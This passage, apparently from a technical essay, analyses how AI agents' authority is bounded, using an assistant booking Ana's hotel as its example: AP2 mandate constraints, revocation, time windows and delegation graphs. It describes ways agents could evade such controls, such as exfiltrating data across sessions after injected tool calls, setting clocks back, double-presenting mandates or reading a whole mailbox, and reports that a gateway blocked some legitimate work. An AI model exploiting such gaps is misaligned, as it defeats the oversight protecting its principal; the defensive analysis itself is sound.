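      "allowed": ["<hotel A>", "<hotel B>", "<hotel C>"] }
  ],
  "cnf": "<the assistant's public key>"
}
```

A refundable double room at hotel A for €380, payable on arrival, meets all of these constraints. The table shows what happens if one detail of that booking changes.

| Change | Check that fails | Who makes the check |
|---|---|---|
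| The price is €410 | `amount_range` | Credential provider |
| The price is $380 | `amount_range` (currency) | Credential provider |
| The assistant uses Ana's other card | `allowed_payment_instruments` | Credential provider |
| Payment is due on 10 December | `execution_date` | Credential provider |
| The room is non-refundable | `line_items` | Hotel |
| The hotel requests payment for a different checkout | Hash of the checkout | Hotel's payment processor |

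The hotel can do its part without seeing the €400 ceiling. This helps Ana, because a hotel that knows she would pay €400 has less reason to charge €380. But the hotel also checks whether its own room is on her list, and it earns money by accepting. If it accepts a room that isn't on the list, the signed mandates at least let someone repeat the check in a dispute.

The maximum is 40000 because AP2 counts this amount in cents. The example in AP2 incorrectly gives a maximum of 100.50, although the field only allows whole numbers. The separate constraint for a total budget over repeated payments has an example of 1000.00, apparently in whole dollars. A program that read Ana's 40000 as whole euros would let the assistant spend up to a hundred times the intended maximum.

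The payment constraints don't include a nightly rate. If Ana had meant €400 a night, the issuer would have to multiply by three and write the total in cents, 120000. The issuer would then have to rely on the list of rooms to stop the assistant from spending the whole €1,200 on one night. The ceiling also covers only the payment in the mandate, so it doesn't limit a city tax that the hotel collects at the desk.

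The payee and item constraints are lists of particular merchants and products, so they can't directly express "any refundable double in Lisbon". The assistant therefore has to search before Ana signs, and it can't book a better hotel if one has a vacancy on Wednesday. The travel industry could define a constraint with fields for the city, dates and cancellation terms. AP2 allows this if the definition includes a unique name, a schema and a procedure for evaluating the constraint.

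The `reference` constraint ties the two open mandates together, so the assistant can't use Ana's hotel budget to pay for something else. A verifier needs the checkout mandate for the order to evaluate this constraint. But in AP2's description of the purchase, the assistant forwards only the payment mandate to the credential provider, so it isn't clear how the provider could check the constraint before releasing the card details.

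### Why an unknown constraint must fail

Suppose Ana's mandate includes `free_cancellation`, a constraint that a travel association defined after the hotel installed its software. Should the software ignore the constraint?

Under Lizar and Turner's rule for consent receipts it should, but that would be as dangerous here as it was for a maximum price. If the mandate contains the constraints *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the bookings it allows are

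Allowed = { *b* : *c*₁(*b*) ∧ *c*₂(*b*) ∧ … ∧ *c*ₙ(*b*) }

Each constraint can only remove bookings from this set, so leaving one out can only add bookings that the constraint was supposed to exclude. The hotel would accept a booking for a non-refundable room because its software was out of date.

AP2 requires verifiers to treat an unknown constraint as failed. The hotel returns the error `unresolved_constraint`, and the assistant can then ask Ana to approve the finished booking herself. The rule is a fairly minor inconvenience for her, but a bigger one for people who design new constraints. Until enough hotels update their software, adding `free_cancellation` will cause refusals, so operators may be tempted to leave it out.

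Under AP2's privacy rules, the assistant reveals only the list entries that a verifier needs, so hotel A doesn't have to learn that Ana also considered hotels B and C. Hiding entries is safe when the list contains permitted hotels, because a shorter list permits less. But if a new constraint listed forbidden hotels, hiding an entry would remove a prohibition. AP2 requires the definition of each new constraint to specify which fields the assistant can hide, and that definition should not let it hide prohibitions.

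### Fields that only describe

Even when a hotel knows every constraint, some of what Ana wants may not be checkable. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) distinguishes fields that a machine can enforce, such as the amount, payee and merchant, from fields that only describe the purchase and provide "informational context", such as the product name, brand, colour and size.

One of Mastercard's examples is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Software can compare a price of $280 with the $300 limit and match the merchant's identifier. If the request also specified a dark grey racket and the shop listed its racket as "anthracite", somebody would have to decide whether the colours match. A language model could probably do so, but two verifiers with different models might disagree, and the shop writes the product description that the model would read.

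Colour and size become enforceable if the shop gives every variant its own identifier. In AP2's sample mandate, the identifier of a limited-edition shoe includes the colour gold and the women's size 9. The verifier only checks whether the identifier in the checkout is on the list, so it doesn't need to interpret the colour or size. The same check works for Ana's refundable room. A match shows that the hotel sold the product it calls `A-double-flex-1214-3n`, but Ana depends on the hotel to honour free cancellation under that label.

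If Ana also asks for a quiet room, the hotel probably has no identifier for "quiet". The word can still go into a descriptive field, where it may guide the assistant's choice and help her complain later. But the trusted surface should show her which of her wishes the verifiers will enforce, because she might otherwise reasonably assume that "quiet" is as binding as "€400".

### Conditions on the state of the world

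A purchase can satisfy every constraint on price, payee and item and still be a bad idea because something else has changed. *Verifiable Intent — environment.\* Constraint Family* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a valid mandate to buy shares on an exchange that has halted trading. The Internet-Draft defines a common form for conditions outside the transaction, initially for Verifiable Intent.

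Ana would like the assistant to book only if the conference is still going ahead. The draft doesn't define such a constraint, but one could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "environment.event_status",
  "attestation_url": "https://conference.example/status",
  "max_attestation_age": 3600,
  "issuer": "https://conference.example",
  "key_id": "status-key-1"
}
```

When the assistant tries to book, the verifier fetches a signed statement, called an attestation, from the organizer's address. It checks the attestation's signature and age, and whether the conference is going ahead. The verifier must do this itself because it can't rely on the assistant's word. Borthwick and Msebenzi require the record to identify the attestation's issuer and key, because otherwise someone who changed the address could supply a statement validly signed with their own key.

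The `max_attestation_age` field is in seconds, so here the statement can be up to an hour old. If the organizer signs "going ahead" at 13:20 and cancels the conference at 13:30, the verifier can still accept the statement at 14:10. Borthwick and Msebenzi call this window the main exploitable weakness of such constraints, so they forbid a default, and whoever issues the mandate has to set the value. With a limit of sixty seconds, the assistant would be unlikely to book after a cancellation, but a short outage on the organizer's website would block the booking.

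Some systems can check a condition and carry out the action as one operation that either succeeds completely or has no effect. An ordinary card payment doesn't work that way, so there is always some delay between the check and the payment.

All environmental constraints in a mandate must hold, so Ana can't express "book if the conference is confirmed or if my manager approves" by adding two constraints. The verifier evaluates these constraints before it checks the price or payee. It must evaluate every constraint, even after one fails, so that the refusal lists each condition that did not hold and is easier to understand.

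The verifier takes on a new risk when it fetches an address from someone else's record, because an attacker could enter the address of a machine inside the hotel's own network. The draft's first version, from May, therefore required verifiers to use encrypted connections, refuse private network addresses and follow at most one redirect.

A valid signature also doesn't make the organizer's statement true. A misconfigured website can publish wrong statements, and Borthwick and Msebenzi suggest that verifiers temporarily stop relying on an issuer known to be publishing them. The two constraint types proposed so far concern stock exchanges and cryptocurrency wallets. Each comes from one of the draft's authors or his project, and Borthwick has disclosed a patent that covers the wallet check. A related draft, *The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026), proposes a similar gate in which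 the agent acts or halts depending on a signed result.

### Conditions on what the agent has already done

Conditions on an agent's earlier actions can prevent harm that can't be detected from any single request. The survey by Zhou and Zhang describes Bounded Agents as a system that keeps a record of the session and uses it to reject prohibited combinations of actions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) places this check in a gateway between the agent and all its tools, where the agent's model can't alter the record.

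The gateway has a set *X* of pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session. If *H* contains the types of action already taken, the gateway refuses a new action of type *t* whenever

{*h*, *t*} ∈ *X* for some *h* in *H*

For example, *X* might contain the pair "read confidential data" and "send externally". The agent can do either, but once it has read confidential data, it can't send anything externally. Rules can also cover longer sequences. An agent could read a secret, copy it into a shared document and then send the document to a colleague without using the forbidden pair, but a rule against those three steps in that order would stop it.

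Muruaga tested the gateway on existing collections of simulated attacks. In one test, the software inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's session, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. No attempt to send data out succeeded with the gateway in place, compared with 75% to 100% without it, depending on the type of task.

These results depend on a complete set of forbidden pairs. In another test, the full set blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but after Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. He wrote the sets for the kinds of task in the tests, so a company that writes its own could easily leave a gap of that size. The gateway also clears its history when a session ends, so an agent could read the data in one session and send it in the next. Forbidding pairs can't stop harm that takes only one permitted action. In the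 same collection, 60.4% of the direct attacks, such as an unwanted transfer, still succeeded.

The gateway also blocked some legitimate work. Across all tasks, the agent's completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved certain risky actions. In the travel tasks, which are closest to Ana's, the agent completed 59.8% without the gateway and 55.7% with it, but simulated approval removed the difference.

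The gateway's rules can block legitimate work such as Ana's errand. Her assistant has to read her mail to find the conference dates and then send them to a hotel, but the gateway forbids that pair of actions. Muruaga lets the person who starts the session declare both actions in advance, which lifts the ban on that pair. But this would also let the assistant send the hotel other information from her mail. A separate action type for booking would be safer, because Ana could allow reading and booking while the ban on other external messages stayed in force.

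Even then, the gateway wouldn't detect it if the assistant put Ana's passport number in the "special requests" field. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) proposes judging a pending action by its content and where that content came from, as well as by the session's history. A gateway could then allow the dates and block the passport number, if it could trace both values from the mailbox to the form.

### Purpose

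Suppose Ana's record permits the assistant to read her mail "to find the conference dates". Her mailbox has 20,000 messages. A search for "Lisbon conference" would return three messages, one of which contains the dates. The assistant instead opens all 20,000, including letters from her doctor and a colleague's account of his divorce. Most people would say that the assistant went beyond its permission, but it is hard to write a rule that would count this as a violation.

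A request doesn't include its purpose. An assistant that opens message 4,512 to look for dates sends the mail service the same request as one that opens it to build an advertising profile. If the service receives only the requests, it has to treat both assistants alike. AAE doesn't address this problem, and its statement of purpose is text for auditors.

Researchers on databases and privacy worked on the problem long before there were AI agents to apply it to. One approach labels data with permitted purposes. In *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (2005), Byun, Bertino and Li arrange purposes in a tree, much like the Data Privacy Vocabulary. Each piece of data has a set *A* of allowed purposes and a set *F* of forbidden ones. A program states its purpose *p*, and the database grants access if

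*p* ∈ *A*↓ and *p* ∉ *F*↕

Here *A*↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree, while *F*↕ contains the forbidden purposes and everything above or below them. *F*↕ includes the purposes above because a program that asked for data for a general purpose could otherwise use it for a forbidden one.

If Ana's mail service had labelled each message, the assistant could state "travel planning" and get the message from the conference organizer but not the doctor's letters. But nobody labels e-mail this way. If the whole mailbox had the label "personal assistance", with travel planning below it in the tree, the assistant could open all 20,000 messages. The database can check whether a program may state a purpose, but not whether the statement is true, so the assistant with the advertising profile would also state "travel planning".

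Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum took a different approach in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006). Contextual integrity is Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its social context. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, for example, but not to an employer. The paper turns such expectations into logical rules about messages. In simplified form, whenever someone sends a message *m* that contains information of type *t* about a person *q*,

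send(*sender*, *recipient*, *m*) ∧ contains(*m*, *q*, *t*) → (at least one permissive rule applies) ∧ (every restrictive rule holds)

The rules can refer to the roles of the three people and to earlier or later events, such as the patient's agreement.

When the assistant opens a message, the mail service sends it information, so these rules apply. One rule could let a travel assistant receive event details about its principal, and another could forbid it to receive health information. The service would then withhold the doctor's letters. It would also withhold the message about the divorce, because the rules depend on whom the information is about. Purpose labels chosen by Ana might miss that message. But the service would have to classify every message correctly. The rules also control where information goes, not the purpose for which it is requested. An assistant could still receive the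 conference message and use it for an advertising profile, although another rule might stop it from passing the profile on.

In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing hold that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose, even if the action doesn't succeed. For example, a doctor who orders a test that finds nothing still ordered it for treatment.

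To make this precise, they use a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of the results and a reward for achieving the purpose. A plan's value is the reward it can be expected to bring,

*V* = E[ Σ *γ*ⁱ *r*ᵢ ]

where *r*ᵢ is the reward at step *i* and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The auditor works out which plans have the highest value and excludes those with redundant actions, which the agent could have skipped without losing anything. If the agent's log doesn't fit any remaining plan, the agent wasn't acting only for that purpose.

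This gives the intuitive answer for Ana's mailbox. Suppose finding the dates is worth 1, opening a message subtracts 0.00001, and later rewards count in full. A search followed by opening three messages is then worth at least 0.99997, while opening everything is worth 0.8. Even if opening messages had no penalty, every message opened after the one with the dates would be redundant.

The result changes if the search finds nothing, perhaps because the organizer wrote "our December meeting" and put the dates in an attachment. The best available plan might then be to open messages one after another, which could include the doctor's letter. Reading the letter would seem to serve the purpose, since the assistant would be looking for the dates, so a purpose alone may not give Ana the privacy she wants. Zhou and Zhang make a related point about an assistant that can process records itself or send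 them to an outside service. Both plans achieve the goal, but only the second discloses the records to another company.

The planning account is impractical for a mail service that has to decide immediately, because it needs a model of everything the assistant could have done and what the assistant knew at the time. It also assumes that the assistant plans well, so an honest but clumsy assistant would look guilty. Even a log that fits a good plan is inconclusive, because the assistant may have had a second aim that required the same steps.

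The account is more useful for an audit, especially since software can repeat a task. An auditor could give Ana's assistant the same errand again with access to only the search results. If it still found the dates, it didn't need the other 19,997 messages. Wu and colleagues already test agent skills for excess authority in a similar way, by removing an action and checking whether the task still succeeds.

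Before the assistant starts, it is more practical to replace the purpose with limits that a machine can check. In Muruaga's system, the person who starts the session declares the task in a sentence and lists the permitted resources and actions and any forbidden resources. In her declaration, Ana could allow the assistant to search her mail and open the results, but forbid it to open anything from her doctor. The gateway checks the forbidden resources first, and the declaration can only narrow what the assistant may already do.

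The gateway compares requests with these lists and doesn't interpret the sentence, so it can miss a wrong action of a permitted type. In Muruaga's tests, such declarations reduced the success rate of data manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks of any kind that still succeeded, 12 created an unwanted calendar entry while the agent was doing a task that also involved writing data.

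A language model could catch some of these by judging whether each step is relevant to the task. Task Shield, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, checks whether an action contributes to what the user asked for. Zhou and Zhang point out that being relevant doesn't make an action authorized. A system should therefore use the model's judgement only to refuse actions that the record would otherwise allow. If the search for the Lisbon conference finds nothing, opening the other messages may be relevant to the task, but the assistant should still ask Ana first.

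## When the authorization starts, ends and can be withdrawn

By January the conference will be over, and the assistant will have no reason to search Ana's mail for its dates or book a room near it. A record that contains only actions and conditions would still let it do both. The record therefore has to limit when the assistant may act and how often. "When" can mean any of five times:

| Time | In Ana's case | Where to find it |
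|---|---|---|
| Ana agrees | Monday 7 December, 18:00 in New York | `iat` in AP2, log timestamp in DRP |
| The authority starts | The same moment | `not_before` in AAE |
| The authority ends | Friday 11 December, midnight | `not_after` in AAE, `exp` in AP2 |
| The assistant books | Wednesday 9 December | The hotel's log |
| The hotel deletes its copy of the record | Perhaps years later | The hotel's retention rules |

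These times are independent. If Ana's manager won't approve the trip until Tuesday, Ana can agree on Monday and have the authority start on Tuesday. An AAE file can contain two start times, one for the permission and an optional one for the credential around it. Kroehl requires the verifier to wait for the later one.

The hotel also shouldn't delete the record when the authority ends, since Ana may dispute the charge in February. Kroehl advises issuers to keep whatever is needed to check a retired key's signatures for at least as long as records signed with that key can remain valid. That minimum would be too short for Ana's dispute, which could come after the authority has ended.

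### Whether the last moment counts

Suppose the issuer sets Ana's authorization to end at 05:00:00 UTC on Saturday, midnight in New York, and the booking request arrives at exactly that second. The format determines whether the hotel should accept the request.

*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015) defines a common format for signed tokens. A JWT's `exp` field holds the time "on or after which" a verifier must refuse the token, according to *ExpirationClaim*, a page in the documentation for the Vapor web framework. X.509 certificates, which websites use to identify themselves to browsers, follow RFC 5280, set out in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008). This standard counts both the start and end times as valid, according to DigiCert's *Setting the "validTo" time on certificates*, so a certificate, unlike a JWT, is still valid at its stated end time.

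| Format | Rule for the end time | Request at exactly 05:00:00 |
|---|---|---|
| JWT | Refuse on or after it | Refused |
| X.509 | The end is part of the period | Accepted |
| AAE | Refuse after it | Accepted |
| DRP | Refuse if it is earlier than now | Accepted |

One second hardly matters for a hotel booking, but it has caused trouble for companies that issue certificates. X.509 includes both the start and end times in a certificate's validity period, so a certificate that runs from midnight to the following midnight lasts 86,401 seconds. DigiCert notes that industry rules round an extra second up to a full day, so a certificate for 397 days and one second counts as 398 days. Kushner (2020), in *EJBCA performs incorrect calculation of validities*, reported that the certificate software EJBCA did not treat the validity period as inclusive and issued certificates that were valid for a second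 too long. This broke the rules only for certificates meant to last exactly 398 days.

Programmers can easily get the JWT rule wrong too. *JSON Web Token*, part of the documentation for the Python library python-jose, describes `exp` as the time "after which" the token is invalid, which would make the token still valid at the `exp` time itself. yajwt's *JWT.Claim.Exp* gives both this version and the correct one on the same page.

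The JWT rule seems better for authorization records because consecutive windows then have no overlap or gap between them. If Ana's weekly allowance of €100 ends at 05:00:00 and the next one starts at 05:00:00, both records are valid under AAE for that second. Ending the old record at 04:59:59 would avoid the overlap, but neither record would cover a request made half a second later.

### From "by Friday" to a timestamp

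Friday ends at `2026-12-12T00:00:00Z` in Lisbon and at `2026-12-12T05:00:00Z` in New York. AAE accepts only UTC times, so all verifiers read the same moment from the record, but they can't tell which city's time the issuer meant. The trusted surface should therefore show Ana "until midnight on Friday, New York time" and let her correct it before she signs.

AP2 describes a payment's `execution_date` as an ISO 8601 date, but the limits in its example are full timestamps. If the assistant enters only "2026-12-14", the credential provider has to guess when that day begins before it can compare the date with a limit.

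Lisbon is usually five hours ahead of New York, but the difference is four hours from 14 to 28 March 2027, because New York moves its clocks forward two weeks before Lisbon does. Software that converts Ana's words has to look up the rules for the date she means rather than always add five hours.

Durations are harder to interpret than deadlines. If Ana gives her assistant permission for "one month" on 31 January 2027, the permission could end on 28 February (the last day of the next month), 2 March (30 days later) or 3 March (31 days later). AP2 has a `MONTHLY` frequency for repeated payments and requires each payment to be "sufficiently separated in time" from the previous one, but it doesn't define a month for this purpose. If Ana's shared office charges her on the last day of every month, the payments on 31 January and 28 February are only 28 days apart. A credential provider that counts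 a month as 30 days would refuse the second payment.

Even the length of a day can be ambiguous. Jones counts every day as 86,400 seconds, but 14 March 2027 lasts only 23 hours in New York. For a single deadline, the issuer can avoid this ambiguity by calculating the exact moment once and writing it into the record. For repeated payments, a list of dates would be safer than a word like "monthly".

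### Whose clock decides

Computers' clocks differ, so verifiers usually allow some tolerance. The JWT standard permits a small leeway, normally no more than a few minutes, and Nelson recommends up to 300 seconds for DRP. With five minutes of tolerance, Ana's authorization effectively ends at 05:05, and the argument about the last second no longer matters. The effect is much larger on short windows, since a token meant to last 60 seconds could work for six minutes. Kroehl recommends keeping the tolerance as small as possible for high-value actions.

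In DRP the agent itself checks the receipt before it acts. If it relied on its own clock, it could extend its authority by setting the clock back, so Nelson makes the log's timestamp authoritative and requires an outside timestamp service to produce it. If the service is unreachable, the log may record local time marked as unverified, but this isn't sufficient in production.

The draft is less clear about which timestamp the agent should check. The receipt gets a timestamp when it enters the log on Monday. A check that compared this timestamp with the window would pass even in January, because Monday will always lie within the window. The check needs the time of the action. Nelson's pseudocode compares the window with `NOW()` but doesn't specify whose clock supplies it. If the hotel runs the check, it can use its own clock, which the assistant can't change.

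### How often and how much

A time window that ends on Friday doesn't stop the assistant from booking a room every hour until then. The simplest remedy is a single-use record. AAE has a `single_use` field, and a verifier that accepts a record marked this way must refuse it after that.

The verifier has to track which single-use records it has accepted. A hotel's booking system may run on several servers. If two of them receive the same record at the same moment and each checks only its own memory, both will accept it. Kroehl therefore requires the servers to share one list of used records and to check and update it in a single step. A verifier that can't keep such a list must reject every single-use record.

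But the list belongs to one verifier, so using the record there doesn't invalidate it elsewhere. Three hotels could each accept Ana's single-use record once and book her a room.

Kroehl's draft is also inconsistent about what uses up a record. In one passage, the first successful authorization does. But the verification procedure, which verifiers must follow in order, marks the record as used before checking the action and the price. Under a literal reading, a hotel that rejected a €410 room for exceeding the price limit would still use up the record, and the assistant couldn't use it again to book a room at €380.

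#### Rates

AAE's `rate_limit` sets a maximum number of actions per window, such as 10 per hour, but the draft doesn't specify when the window starts. If the verifier resets its counter on the hour, the assistant can take 10 actions at 13:58 and 10 more at 14:01, for a total of 20 in three minutes. A limit of *n* actions per fixed window allows bursts of up to 2*n* across the boundary between windows.

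A sliding window prevents this. At 14:01 the verifier counts ten actions in the previous 60 minutes and refuses the next one until 14:58. It has to store the times of the last ten actions instead of a single counter, but this is little extra data. Neither method helps if the assistant divides its requests between two booking sites, since each site counts only the actions it has accepted.

#### Recurrence and budgets

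AP2 can limit repeated payments over a longer period. If Ana wants the assistant to pay €80 a month for her shared office for a year, her open payment mandate could include these constraints:

```json
[
  { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
    "frequency": "MONTHLY", "max_occurrences": 12 },
  { "type": "payment.budget",
    "currency": "EUR", "max": 960 }
]
```

To evaluate these constraints, the verifier has to keep a record of when and how often the assistant has presented the mandate, and how much it has spent. For the budget constraint, the verifier adds the new amount to the amounts of the earlier closed mandates and compares the sum with the maximum.

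AP2's wording leaves some gaps. The number of payments is acceptable if `max_occurrences` is greater than or equal to "the current occurrences". If that count leaves out the payment under review, a thirteenth payment passes this check, because the count is still twelve. In Ana's case the budget would block it, since 13 × €80 is €1,040. The required interval runs from the previous presentation, whether or not it led to a payment. If the bank declines the card on 31 March, the assistant might have to wait a month to try again. The budget constraint also has no rule for refunds.

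#### Presenting the same mandate twice

Ana's hotel mandate has no recurrence constraint and should lead to only one booking. Under AP2, an agent that has presented an open mandate must not present another until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous one. This rule is meant to stop an agent from approving several purchases with one open mandate.

This rule binds the agent, which is odd because AP2 treats an agent run by a language model as a potential attacker. A faulty or manipulated agent could ignore the rule and send the mandate to hotels A and B at once. The credential provider would be a better place for the check, because it could refuse to release Ana's card details twice under one open mandate, as long as both requests reached the same provider.

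An honest assistant may instead be blocked unnecessarily. If hotel A never answers, the assistant has no rejection receipt and can't try hotel B, even though hotel A may never have received the request. Zhou and Zhang recommend treating the outcome as unknown until the service confirms what happened. Before the assistant sends a booking, a shared record should reserve the one room Ana allowed, so that no other agent can use the same allowance. Every attempt at the booking should carry the same identifier so the hotel can recognize a repeat.

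Those are standard techniques for ordinary software, but agents make them less reliable. After a timeout, an agent may change its plan instead of repeating the request. Ana's assistant might ask for a twin room instead of a double, or use a different booking site. The new request would have a new identifier, and both bookings could succeed.

### Withdrawing the authorization

On Wednesday morning the organizer cancels the conference, and Ana tells the assistant to stop. Its file still has a valid signature and an end time on Saturday, so the hotel has to learn about the withdrawal, or revocation, some other way.

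A chat message should be enough to withdraw an authorization, but not to raise the €400 ceiling. Someone who forges a withdrawal can inconvenience Ana by stopping a booking, but can't spend her money. As with consent under the GDPR, withdrawal doesn't undo what happened before it. If the assistant has already booked a room, Ana has to cancel the booking under the hotel's terms.

The hotel can find out about a withdrawal in three main ways. It can ask the issuer about each record when the assistant presents it. It can regularly download a list of withdrawn records, as Cooper's standard provides for certificates. Or the issuer can give the assistant records that last only a few minutes and stop renewing them when Ana withdraws her authorization.

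| Method | Delay | What the issuer learns | If the issuer's service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online check | Seconds | Which hotel asked about which record, and when | The hotel refuses the booking or takes a risk |
| Status list, downloaded hourly | Up to an hour | That the hotel downloaded the list | The hotel can use its last copy for a while |
| Ten-minute records | Up to ten minutes | That the assistant is still active | The assistant loses its authority within ten minutes |

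The privacy loss from online checks grows with use. If Ana's assistant uses the same issuer for hotels, doctors and shops, the issuer can piece together a fairly complete account of her life from the queries alone. A status list reveals much less to the issuer, because the hotel looks up Ana's record on its own computer.

To estimate how much an agent can still do after a withdrawal, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest the formula

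*N* = *v* × (TTL + *δ*)

where *v* is the agent's rate of actions, TTL is how long the verifier relies on stored information, and *δ* is the time the news takes to arrive. An agent that takes ten actions an hour, with an hourly list and a delivery delay of six minutes, could take 10 × 1.1 = 11 more actions. For an assistant that may book only one room, the delay matters less than whether the booking comes before or after the hotel's next download.

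#### What AAE and DRP do about withdrawal

An AAE record can include a web address for online checks. If it does, the hotel must query the address over an encrypted connection and refuse the record if it gets no usable answer. Kroehl allows exceptions only for low-risk actions, and the hotel must document them and log their use.

In the current draft, however, verifiers shouldn't query the address until they have a safe way to make outgoing requests. Until then, they must reject any record that contains such an address. An issuer that wants hotels to accept Ana's record therefore has to leave the address out, and hotels can then learn about a withdrawal only from information they already have, such as a status list. For now, short lifetimes are the more dependable choice in AAE.

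DRP's verification starts with a revocation check, but a verifier can choose an offline mode that skips it. The result must then show that revocation was not checked. An issuer can forbid offline verification by setting `revocationRequired` to true. The default is false, so an offline verifier could accept Ana's receipt on Wednesday afternoon. True would be a better default for receipts that allow spending.

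The end of the window also limits how long a withdrawal must stay published. *Certificates need not be limited to the CA's validity period* (2019) quotes RFC 5280, which defines a certificate's validity period as the time during which its issuer promises to maintain information about its status. Agents' records could work the same way, which would keep status lists short. But if Ana disputes a booking in February, someone will need to know whether she withdrew on Wednesday before or after the hotel accepted the booking. The issuer should therefore keep a timestamped entry in its archive after removing it from the public list.

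#### Actions already under way

Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of a withdrawal depends on how far an action has progressed, so even an immediate withdrawal may come too late. If Ana withdraws access to her mailbox, the assistant can't open more messages, but it still has the ones it read. If it has already sent the booking request, cancelling its credential doesn't cancel the request, so somebody has to contact the hotel. If it has given the hotel her passport number, no access system can take it back.

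After a timeout, Ana may not know which of these situations she is in. The withdrawal stops the assistant from trying again, but she still can't tell from it whether the first attempt succeeded.

### Withdrawal in a graph of agents

When one agent has passed authority to others, a withdrawal should reach them too. If an AAE issuer can't reach every record below a parent record, it must still withdraw the parent and report the process as incomplete. Verifiers then treat any descendant whose status is unknown as invalid.

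Withdrawing permission is straightforward if every agent has one parent, but agents often share specialists. Suppose Ana uses a travel assistant and a work assistant, and both delegate to the same booking agent, which delegates to a payment agent. Ana then withdraws the travel assistant's permission to use the booking agent. If software cancels everything below that link, the work assistant also loses access to the booking agent, although nobody withdrew its permission.

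VERA, the system that Liu and colleagues propose, withdraws a single link, which they call an edge. An agent keeps its authority as long as one unbroken path of delegations still leads to it. If *G* is the graph of delegations, *e* the withdrawn link and reach(*G*) the set of agents that some path reaches, the agents that lose their authority are

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

This set contains the agents that at least one path reached before the withdrawal and no path reaches afterwards. In Ana's case the set is empty, because the path through the work assistant still reaches the booking and payment agents.

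If she withdraws both assistants' links to the booking agent together, the booking agent and the payment agent should both lose their authority. Software that handled the two withdrawals separately and combined the results would let both agents keep it, because removing either link alone leaves the other in place. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random graphs and found that combining separate results left at least one agent wrongly authorized in about 21% of them.

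Agents can also stay wrongly authorized if a company cancels only the delegations it can see. For example, a payment agent run by another company may stay active after every delegation path to it is gone.

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and in 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several parents. They withdrew 320 links to agents that had another valid parent. VERA kept the agent active each time, while cancelling everything below the link removed it each time. Cancelling only within one company failed in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another company. The repeated runs aren't independent, and the researchers designed the workflows themselves, so these numbers don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

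A hotel can check VERA's result without asking a central service. For each agent that keeps its authority, the hotel receives an intact chain of signed delegations. For each agent that loses its authority, the hotel receives a complete signed list of the delegations that agent had accepted, so nobody can hide a chain that is still valid. VERA doesn't send withdrawal notices, so the delays in the earlier table still apply.

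The rule also assumes that any one path is enough to authorize a booking. If Ana's employer requires both assistants to agree, losing one link should stop the booking. If the travel assistant passed on a limit of €400 and the work assistant one of €100, losing the travel assistant's link should leave the booking agent with only the €100 limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such policies need a different rule. AAE might handle the second case without a different rule, because the booking agent would hold a separate record from each assistant. Cancelling the travel assistant's record would leave the work assistant's record valid with its own limit.

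### Valid but out of date

A principal may have lost the authority behind a record even if the record is genuine, has not expired and was never withdrawn. DRP's authority-state commitment, a hash of Ana's roles and entitlements, is supposed to detect this.

The check runs only if whoever calls the verifier supplies Ana's current roles and entitlements. A hotel has no access to her employer's personnel system, so it would normally skip the check, and the receipt would pass even if her roles or entitlements had changed. The employer could run the check itself before the assistant contacts the hotel. But the hash covers all of Ana's roles, groups and attributes, so joining the office cycling group could have the same effect on the check as losing her travel budget. By default, DRP permits the action and asks for a new authorization, which is sensible if she has joined the cycling group but not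 if she has lost the budget. A hash of the hotel limit alone would be more useful.

Kroehl writes that the time limits in AAE restrict when an authorization is valid but "do not make it fresh". He leaves freshness for a later version because it conflicts with the aim that an auditor should be able to take the record and the transaction and reach the same decision as the hotel did. If the decision also depended on what Ana's employer allowed at 14:10 on Wednesday, the auditor would need that information too. One solution would be for the employer to sign a dated statement of the current limit, which the hotel could store with its decision.

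### Actions that cross the end of the window

Suppose the assistant sends its booking request 10 seconds before the authorization ends, and the hotel finishes processing it 20 seconds afterwards. The record should specify which moment counts. The time of sending is a poor choice because the hotel would have to trust the assistant's clock. The time of completion is unfair to Ana because a slow server could make a request sent on time fail. The best choice is probably when the hotel checks the record and commits to the booking.

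Login systems have faced a similar question. Jones's *Clarify meaning of exp claim in ID Token* explains that people mistook a login token's expiry time for the end of the session, when the token only has to be valid at the start. Checking only at the start works for a single booking, but a session that starts on Friday evening could go on for days. If the assistant can take further actions during that session, the hotel should check the record again for each one.

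Approval can also come after the record has expired. Under AAE, a hotel can put a request on hold until Ana decides. It might do so on Friday evening, and the record might expire before she approves on Sunday. Kroehl lists the reasons a verifier must reject approval of a held request, and the record's expiry isn't among them. This makes sense if Ana approves the booking herself, because her approval is a new act of consent. But a record can also name other people who may approve, and their power to approve should probably end when the record expires.

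#### Scheduling an action for later

An action scheduled during the authorization window can take effect after the window closes, as with Ana's booking. She wants to pay on arrival, so the assistant makes the booking on Wednesday and the hotel charges her card on 14 December, two days after the authorization ends. If the credential provider applied the end time to the charge, it would have to refuse every booking like this.

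Such a record needs two time windows, one for when the assistant may make commitments and one for when those commitments may take effect. In AP2, the `exp` field sets when the mandate expires, and the `execution_date` constraint sets when the payment may happen. The constraint's earliest and latest dates are both optional, and Ana's mandate has only the earliest, 14 December. An assistant that misread the hotel's terms could therefore schedule the payment for June. Adding 17 December as the latest date would prevent that.

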